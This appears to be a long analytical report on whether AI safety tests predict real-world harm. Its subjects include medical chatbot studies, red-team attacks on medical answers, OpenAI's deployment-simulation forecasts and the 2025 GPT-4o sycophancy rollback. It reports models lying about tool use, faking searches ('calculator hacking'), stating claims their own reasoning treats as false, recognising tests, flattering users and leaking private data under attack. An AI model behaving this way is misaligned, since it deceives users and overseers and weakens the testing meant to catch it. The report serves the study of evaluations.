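Command R+ did worst when tested alone and best in conversation with users, but those users listed the fewest relevant conditions. The differences in the last two columns are small compared with their uncertainty, so the change in ranking may be due to chance. Still, a health service that picked Llama 3 for its near-perfect score when tested alone would have had no reason to expect better results from its patients.

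### Where the information was lost

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Oxford data to divide the fall from 95% to 34% into steps. Accuracy dropped to 83% when the models received single messages written by participants instead of the doctors' full scenarios, and to 64% in back-and-forth conversation. The last 30 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. A different order of steps could change the first two figures, and Raman and colleagues warn that the numbers may not apply to other studies.

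The transcripts help to explain the early losses. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16, the participant initially gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. The models' advice could also be inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

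Raman and colleagues conclude that a better benchmark could close only about half of the gap, because the rest depends on what people do with the advice. That may be slightly too pessimistic. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only a little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Many participants therefore had one good suggestion among bad ones and couldn't tell which it was, rather than ignoring clear advice. A benchmark that gives full marks for any relevant condition misses this problem, but deducting marks for wrong suggestions would reveal some of it without human participants.

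### Exam questions and simulated patients as forecasts

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted their results. For 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, they compared each model's score with how well its users did on the matching scenario. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

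Noise may explain part of the lack of correlation. One scenario had only six matching questions, so a single answer could move the exam score by 17 points. But noise is a poor explanation for the gap in scores, because the exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons.

Simulated patients came closer to the results with real users. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models, ten times per scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The drop from the models' own score was a little over half as large as the drop with real users. A developer could have learned from this that conversation makes the models much less useful.

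The simulation was much worse at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. If simulated users of GPT-4o chose the right course of action 30 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real users did so only about 10 points more often. For naming conditions, the simulated and real users' results were unrelated. The simulated users also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

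These comparisons concern how difficult each scenario is. The study tested three models from 2024, too few to establish whether exam questions or simulated patients would identify the safest one. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

Simulated users have similar faults outside medicine. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared them with real people in the United States on tasks for AI agents. On tasks where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded with 30.8% of real users. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, the rate with real users was 39.0%. Because the errors go in both directions, a developer can't correct the simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

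A simulation can also be realistic overall but wrong in its details. *The Average Patient* (2026) gave psychiatric questionnaires to simulated patients and compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score. The individual answers differed from real ones in ways that the distribution of total scores did not show. A simulation that passed a check on overall severity might therefore still be unrealistic for testing a chatbot that responds to particular symptoms.

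### Attacks on correct answers

Red teaming can look for the failures that exam questions miss. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, built AI agents that attack medical answers. They designed the attacks for medicine but ran them on models alone, so their findings are specific to the field but not to a deployed system. They tested 16 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of which dated from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

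The models' median score on MedQA was 86%. For each model, the researchers took 100 questions that it had answered correctly. An attacking agent then altered each question for up to five rounds and stopped as soon as the model gave a wrong answer. It had six kinds of alteration:

- replacing the correct option with a statement that none of the options is correct
- reversing the question, for example to ask which drug is not the best choice
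- adding more plausible wrong options
- inserting an irrelevant story, such as a relative's or pet's illness
- adding cues that favour a wrong answer, such as a patient who insists on their own diagnosis
- changing a measurement to an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 48°C

The study also attacked open-ended answers and tested privacy, bias and hallucination, meaning false or invented content.

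| Test | What counted as a failure | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Altered MedQA questions | A wrong answer after a correct one | 94% |
| Altered HealthBench conversations, six best models | Missing a point of good care that the model had met before | 76% |
| Privacy, direct requests | Sharing protected patient information | 86% |
| Privacy, with an instruction to obey privacy law | The same | 67% |
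| Bias, four kinds of alteration combined | Changing the recommendation | 87% |
| Hallucination | A false medical claim, faulty reasoning or similar error | 74% |

The 94% is the share of questions on which at least one round of attack worked. If each round succeeded 61% of the time, independently of the others, three rounds would reach 94%. Reversing the question worked 60% of the time by itself. Three of the alterations have no close counterpart in a patient's conversation, because patients don't supply answer options or ask which treatment would be wrong. The figure is good evidence that correct exam answers are fragile, but it is little help in estimating how often a patient would get a wrong answer.

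The HealthBench result is more relevant to patients. HealthBench contains open-ended health conversations with physician-written grading criteria. Pan and colleagues used only the irrelevant stories, misleading cues and impossible measurements, which could all occur in real messages. For each of 192 cases, the agent chose a criterion that the model had met, such as referring the person to an emergency department, and rewrote the message once to try to make the model miss it. Physicians judged at least 92% of a sample of these rewrites valid. Some of the failures might have happened without the rewrite, because a model's answers vary between runs.

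The expected number of failures again depends on how often patients write such messages. If their distractions work as well as the agent's, this weakness would cause about 1.5 failures per 100 conversations when 2% of patients write them, and about 15 when 20% do.

In the bias tests, a single sentence appealing to authority, habit or a recent case changed the recommendation 81% of the time. Changes to the patient's identity, language or emotional tone each did so about 24% of the time. The lower figures may matter more in practice, because every patient has an identity and a way of writing, while few messages contain a sentence designed to mislead. But the agent picked whichever identity or style seemed most likely to change the answer, and physicians had selected many of the cases because they were likely to expose bias, so the rate for a random patient would probably be below 24%.

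Selection also affects the hallucination rate. Pan and colleagues used 131 prompts that had always produced hallucinations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a high rate in newer models is unsurprising. The average is uncertain too, because they report 74% overall, but their averages of 62.6% for nine proprietary models and 72.5% for six open ones give a weighted average of about 67%.

MedQA scores gave some indication of robustness. Four models scored over 90% when told that more than one option could be correct. Two of them, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also resisted the attacks longest, although even o4-mini eventually failed on 69% of questions. But DeepSeek-R1 leaked private information in every privacy scenario under attack. On HealthBench, o3 scored highest before the attacks, at 42%, but was no more robust than the other five models.

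### The same advice for different people

All these scores treat an answer as equally safe for everyone. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested that assumption in *Safe for Whom?* using what they call user welfare safety, which is how safe advice is for a particular person who acts on it. In one example, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event. Sensible advice to eat slightly less and exercise more suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

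In the study, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 48 health and personal finance questions based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, and the researchers kept 72. Another model, o3, scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without a profile and then with one. The table shows scores averaged across the three models.

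| What the scorer knew about the user | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low-vulnerability profile | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium-vulnerability profile | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High-vulnerability profile | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The same answers thus fell from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe" when the scorer knew that the user was highly vulnerable. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to the question so that the models could adapt their advice. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below what a scorer without the profile gave. Using the facts that professionals considered most relevant, rather than those that ordinary users said they would mention, made little difference because the two lists were nearly the same.

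The result is strong evidence that what the scorer knows about the user matters, but weaker evidence about harm. The researchers didn't check o3's scores against expert judgments, and nobody acted on the advice. The professionals also built several risks into each high-vulnerability profile, which made low scores likely. A score without profiles could even be right on average and still hide the group most likely to suffer harm. If 80% of users had low vulnerability, 15% medium and 5% high, GPT-5's average for health would be about 5.1, the same as its score without a profile.

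User profiles barely affected how the models ranked. GPT-5 scored highest, or tied for highest, with every kind of profile and without one, and Claude Sonnet 4 always scored lowest. A buyer could have ranked these three models almost as well using the cheaper test without profiles, but would have got the wrong answer about whether any of them was safe for vulnerable patients.

### A stress test of ChatGPT Health

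OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the product itself with 60 written cases. The study used 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race or a relative's opinion, and collected 960 answers. In 52% of responses to emergencies, the product recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

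That rate comes from 64 answers about only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). In another 128 answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the product never recommended care that was too slow. The rate across both sets is 17%, so the result depends heavily on the choice of emergencies.

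Ramaswamy and colleagues found that when a relative or friend played down the symptoms, the recommendation changed in 13% of borderline cases, compared with 3% without such a remark. In Pan and colleagues' automated red team, misleading sentences changed 81% of recommendations. The gap has several possible causes, including differences in the models and cases. Another possible cause is that Ramaswamy and colleagues fixed the remark in advance, while Pan and colleagues' attacking agent chose its sentence to suit the case.

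Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six newer general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used one version of each case and varied the format. On the four emergency cases, the models recommended care that was too slow in 17% of answers when they had to choose a letter, as in the original test, and in 50% when they answered a patient-style message in their own words. All the free-text answers counted as failures advised the patient to get care the same day, which the scorers placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many also told the patient to go to hospital if a particular sign appeared, which a single-message test can't follow up.

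Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't refute the original finding about the product, but they do show that we can't treat 52% as a stable property of AI health advice. The product has also changed. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* reports that by July 2026 it used GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users and GPT-5.5 Instant for others. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used a different set of questions, about breathing problems, and reports that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was too slow in 4.7% of answers and in 8% of high-risk cases.

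One of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings seems more useful to OpenAI than the headline rate, because it identifies a specific fault to repair. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that directs people to a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case that described only symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. A test of the underlying model alone would have missed this, because the banner is part of the product. The finding doesn't show how many users are affected.

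### Following assistants to patient outcomes

The largest of the 2026 outcome studies found better ratings from experts but no clear improvement in patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 clinics of the Kenyan company Penda Health between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients without a full medical degree, to work with or without a language-model assistant. They enrolled 9,691 patients and checked whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

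There was good reason to expect a benefit. OpenAI reports that diagnostic errors fell by 16% in an earlier study of an almost identical tool, which covered 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics. In the trial, experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were also more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had used the assistant. Yet treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the assistant reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the uncertainty ranged from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

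The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. The experts' ratings clearly improved while health improved modestly at most, but this doesn't show that the ratings were wrong. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even much better decisions would prevent few failures.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study of 660 visits to two Nigerian clinics in the first half of 2025, suggests another reason for the difference. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave mixed results. For example, the feedback led workers to drop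 malaria tests that would have been negative but to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. A reviewer who sees only the notes can't tell what the health worker failed to ask or record, so a well-written plan may score well even if it doesn't fit the patient.

The health workers had the same difficulty as the participants in Oxford. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Developers who expect a trained person to filter out bad advice should test whether that person does. The Nigerian study didn't measure harm from the advice, since the physicians treated every patient and the model's feedback never affected care.

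None of these studies shows that a safety test predicted patient outcomes. Each trial compared one assistant with no assistant, so it could not show whether an assistant with a better benchmark score or fewer red-team failures would have done less harm. That would require a very large trial of several assistants with different test results. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

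Other studies with real patients check whether the assistant's diagnosis is correct. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) had the system AMIE interview patients at a primary care clinic and found that its accuracy was high when judged against their final diagnoses. *SymptomAI* (2026) compared the suggestions of a Gemini-based symptom checker with diagnoses that 1,228 users reported. Diagnoses are much more common than deaths or hospital stays, so researchers could compare several assistants using far fewer patients. But the Oxford results show that users can still settle on the wrong condition when the assistant names the right one, so such a comparison would also need to record what each patient understood and did next.

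## OpenAI's forecasts compared with what ChatGPT did after release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares test scores before release with failure rates afterwards for successive versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT. None of the medical studies did this for several assistants, so this is a more direct check of predictive validity than any earlier study. Forecasts based on ordinary conversations were more accurate than those based on deliberately difficult prompts, especially when a failure became much more or less common. Overall, however, they were no more accurate than a forecast of no change.

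### Replaying old conversations

The researchers call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add them to the list.
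4. Fix the scoring instructions, score every answer, and use the failure rate for each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast.
5. After release, score the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the two rates.

The sample contains each type of request in roughly its usual proportion, so nobody has to guess how common hostile or unusual requests are. The method replays only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to the new model. However, early experiments with several turns did not clearly improve the forecasts.

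The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a search.

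The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts in early March 2026, before release. They replaced those forecasts on 20 April, after improving the simulation but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

GPT-5 Thinking scored the answers both before and after release. Using the same scorer makes the two rates comparable, but it also means the forecast predicts what the scorer will flag. If the scorer misses some type of harassment, it will miss it both times, and the forecast will still look accurate. Such scorers do make mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes a poor result on hate to requests to translate offensive text, which the company's policies allow.

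### Prompts that had caused failures before

The researchers compared their method with a test that OpenAI already reports for each new model. The test uses "challenging prompts", real ChatGPT conversations that the company kept because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says that the company introduced this set because its models had nearly mastered an older one, and warns that error rates on the new set "are not representative of average production traffic".

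GPT-5.4 failed 21.0% of the challenging prompts on harassment. In real use, the scorer flagged harassment in 63 of every 100,000 answers, about 330 times less often. This ratio was about 60 for sexual content and over 1,200 for graphic violence, so dividing every score by the same number wouldn't give the real rates.

Both sets of prompts come from ChatGPT, so they are about equally specific to the product. The main difference is that the testers chose one set to be representative and the other to be adversarial. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of selection, but it doesn't test a live red team.

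Turning challenging-prompt scores into forecasts of real rates takes an extra step, which may add errors of its own. For each category, the researchers fitted the formula

log(real rate) = α × log(challenging-prompt failure rate) + β

to the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's score. Three models are very few for estimating two unknowns, α and β. A forecast could fail because the prompts were unrepresentative or because the formula fitted badly.

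### Which failures became more common

Predicting whether a failure will become more or less common is easier than predicting its rate, and doesn't need the formula. Challenging prompts exist for nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gives 27 cases to compare across three changes of model.

| Change in the real rate | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
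| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Neither method did much better than chance on small changes, but these matter least to a release decision. The simulation was clearly better on large changes. It predicted their direction correctly 84% of the time across all 20 categories, including those without challenging prompts.

Three of the challenging prompts' six misses on large changes concern extremism. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all passed every extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change each time, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. These count as failures because a test that every model passes can't predict a change. But they may reflect outdated prompts more than a weakness of adversarial samples in general. The real rates were also tiny, and GPT-5.1's rate of 2 per 100,000 amounts to about four answers in the sample. Excluding extremism,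 the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. The methods then disagreed on only two large changes, both about help with violent crime.

For GPT-5.4, the only release with forecasts made blind to the outcome, the simulation and the challenging prompts each got seven of the nine directions right. The simulation's lead across all 27 cases therefore comes entirely from the two retrospective comparisons. On GPT-5.4's four large changes, however, the simulation got all four directions right and the challenging prompts got two.

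### How close the forecast rates came

The next table compares three forecasts of GPT-5.4's rate of misbehavior per 100,000 answers with the rate after release. The last column gives the rate expected if GPT-5.4 misbehaved exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had.

| Misbehaviour | Observed | Simulation | Challenging prompts | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
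| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

The simulation came closer than the challenging prompts in six of the nine categories. The registered test of the difference gave p = 0.047, which would usually count as just significant. But the same test gave 0.13 on the forecasts registered before release and 0.006 on the revised ones from April. The final figure of 0.047 came after the researchers had seen the outcomes and corrected a mistake that had made the challenging prompts look worse. Williams and colleagues say the result should not be called confirmatory.

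Two categories account for most of the difference. GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt on extremism and on non-violent crime, so the formula's forecasts for those categories were 46 and 16 times too low. Across all nine categories, forecasts from the challenging prompts were off by a factor of 2.9 on average (a geometric mean calculated from the table), compared with 1.5 for the simulation. Without these two, the averages are 1.6 and 1.4. The challenging prompts therefore gave reasonable estimates as long as the model still failed some of them.

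Across all 20 categories and three releases, the correlation between the simulation's forecasts and the observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates was 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change. A high correlation is therefore little evidence that the simulation can predict differences between one model and the next.

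The researchers had planned a harder test. Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, using the score

loss = −(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

Here N is the number of real answers, K is the number the scorer flagged, and p is the forecast rate. A lower loss means the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p-value = 0.66), so the hypothesis failed.

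A few categories largely decided this average, because the score gives large errors on common failures the most weight.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | Observed | Simulation | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as true what the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

The simulation was almost exactly right that lies about tools would triple, but it predicted that false statements would fall by half, and they rose. Its average was worse than the other forecast's, though it would have been better if false statements were left out, and much further behind if lies about tools were. Because a single category can change the result this much, the study can't establish which forecast is better in general.

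The simulation was closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in the first group, and a developer learns which group a category belongs to only after release. Still, a developer who assumes no change will never get a warning, and advance notice that lies about tools will triple may matter more to a release decision than several moderate errors elsewhere.

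### Calculator hacking

The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking," in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall by about 85%, from 11.0 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate for GPT-5.4 was 35.2, more than triple the GPT-5.2 rate and about 21 times the forecast.

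To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in actual use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Such differences accounted for most of the large errors. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulation used different software from the live product to generate answers, and they say they have since fixed this.

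Gringras found that deployment software could change a model's benchmark scores. In OpenAI's case, a difference in software made a forecast based on real conversations inaccurate, so realistic prompts alone did not make the test realistic, at least for a failure that involves a tool.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in these releases. An automated search found it in GPT-5.1's answers to replayed conversations from its predecessor, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. A collection of past failures could hardly have included it, because no earlier model had the fault. But the search was done after release, and Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence because it involves a single, fairly common behaviour.

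OpenAI used the method again in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), this time comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one so that any bias they share cancels out. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% and disallowed mental health responses would fall by roughly 40%. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was only a factor of 1.2. But the simulation had changed so much since April that OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, so the release added nothing to the method's record of forecasts checked against outcomes.

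### Replaying older public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried a public collection, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who used older OpenAI models for free and agreed to share their chats. Like the private sample, WildChat contains ordinary requests, but they come from different users, an older period and a simpler product. Comparing the two can help show how specific a representative sample has to be.

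The researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average. Recent ChatGPT conversations gave a smaller average error, a factor of 1.75, because they match the product more closely. The older WildChat conversations were still of some use, since forecasts based on them correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

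The accuracy of predictions from public chat data depended on the type of failure. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which covers five models, reports that WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and promising to work in the background, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such conversations seldom lead a model into a long task where it could misreport its work.

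Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also appear in published results from Petri, an automated tool that stages artificial scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, although the WildChat prompts are everyday requests and Petri's scenarios are adversarial. This is some evidence that selecting difficult inputs need not distort a ranking of models, even when it makes the failure rates useless as forecasts.

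The agreement has more ordinary explanations, however. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults, such as false statements and poor judgement about when to refuse. Both sets of scores also followed a similar trend over time, so the models' release dates may explain part of the agreement. Nobody checked either ranking against the other companies' real failure rates.

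### Recognizing a test

Another possible advantage of a representative sample is that a model may not realize it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, which it can do only if it has what is called evaluation awareness, the test will underestimate how often it fails in use. This awareness can increase without anyone intending it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers report that the share of safety test runs in which the company's o3 model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during training that was meant to make the model more capable and did not include such tests.

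Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2:

- **Detection.** A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read a complete conversation and judged whether it came from real use or a test.
- **Stated awareness.** A monitor read the model's reasoning and looked for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
- **Metagaming.** Another monitor looked for any reasoning about how someone might grade or watch the model. This is a broader measure, because a model can worry about getting caught without believing that it is in a test.

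| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Stated awareness | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8%, in alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The simulated conversations were much closer to real ones. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the detector labelled 5.1% of them as tests. The other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

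The detection figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognize a test when asked to look for one, but not that it did so while answering. The detector relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Stated awareness is closer to what a developer needs to know, but it misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down.

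Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain why the challenging prompts gave worse forecasts. The traditional tests in this experiment were coding tasks, mathematics problems, and staged scenarios that invite cheating or deception, and did not include the challenging prompts. OpenAI says evaluation awareness isn't a problem for its tests drawn from real traffic. The study didn't measure whether awareness made any forecast less accurate. It shows that replayed conversations look like real use to a model and, separately, that they forecast large changes better than the challenging prompts do.

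Replays resemble real use less closely for newer models that work as agents. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Another language model simulated the responses of files and tools, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could do real damage. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original work was 0.76%, but that comparison is rough because a mixture of models did the work.

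Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in these replays, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Stated awareness of being tested doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because the gap was slightly larger among tasks where neither model mentioned a test. Some of the drop could reflect poorer detection, because the scorer judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning and, according to the same system card, Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

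Awareness was higher still in artificial scenarios. The testing group Apollo found that Astra expressed it in 50.6% of runs at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its scenarios were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

### Whose conversations, and which harms

The forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded products other companies build on OpenAI's models. People may well choose temporary chats for the sensitive or hostile requests that matter most. If so, the failure rate across all of ChatGPT would be higher than the one in the study.

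The rates being forecast were also unstable. The researchers measured GPT-5.4's rates over two weeks in March 2026, starting a week after release. In earlier releases, a typical category's rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between successive models. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions may account for some of this. A forecast could match the first few weeks and be wrong by the summer, particularly if a new feature changed what people used ChatGPT for.

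All the evidence comes from one company studying its own models. It shows how the models misbehaved, not whether anyone was harmed, because Williams and colleagues did not track what users did with the answers.

The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomes OpenAI's shift towards measuring how often failures occur in real traffic, arguing that it matters little if a determined user can extract a hateful statement when such statements are rare in practice. That reasoning doesn't apply when a user extracts help with a weapon. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and that it still needs red teaming to look for rarer failures.

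## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests in April 2025

Tests can miss common failures as well as rare ones. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed even their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with real users. Some expert testers who had chatted with the model thought it "felt" slightly off. Their doubts were correct, but a single case is weak evidence that such doubts usually predict trouble.

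### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI explained the failure briefly on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and at greater length on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and the update reached everyone the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, the company had decided that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

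OpenAI traced the fault to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

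### What the checks measured

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Small trial | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |
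| Expert testers | Free conversation with the model | Some thought it felt slightly off |

The safety evaluation result comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation for which Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The other results come from OpenAI.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had already decided that its models should avoid it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, had a section on the subject. The company was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the release process. Testing for sycophancy was already possible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed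 a test for it in 2022.

The safety evaluations focused on harmful requests. But a sycophantic model can also hurt someone who has asked for nothing forbidden, for example by praising their plan to stop taking medication. OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle. OpenAI mentions no red-team exercise in either of its accounts of the update, so this case can't show whether one would have found the problem.

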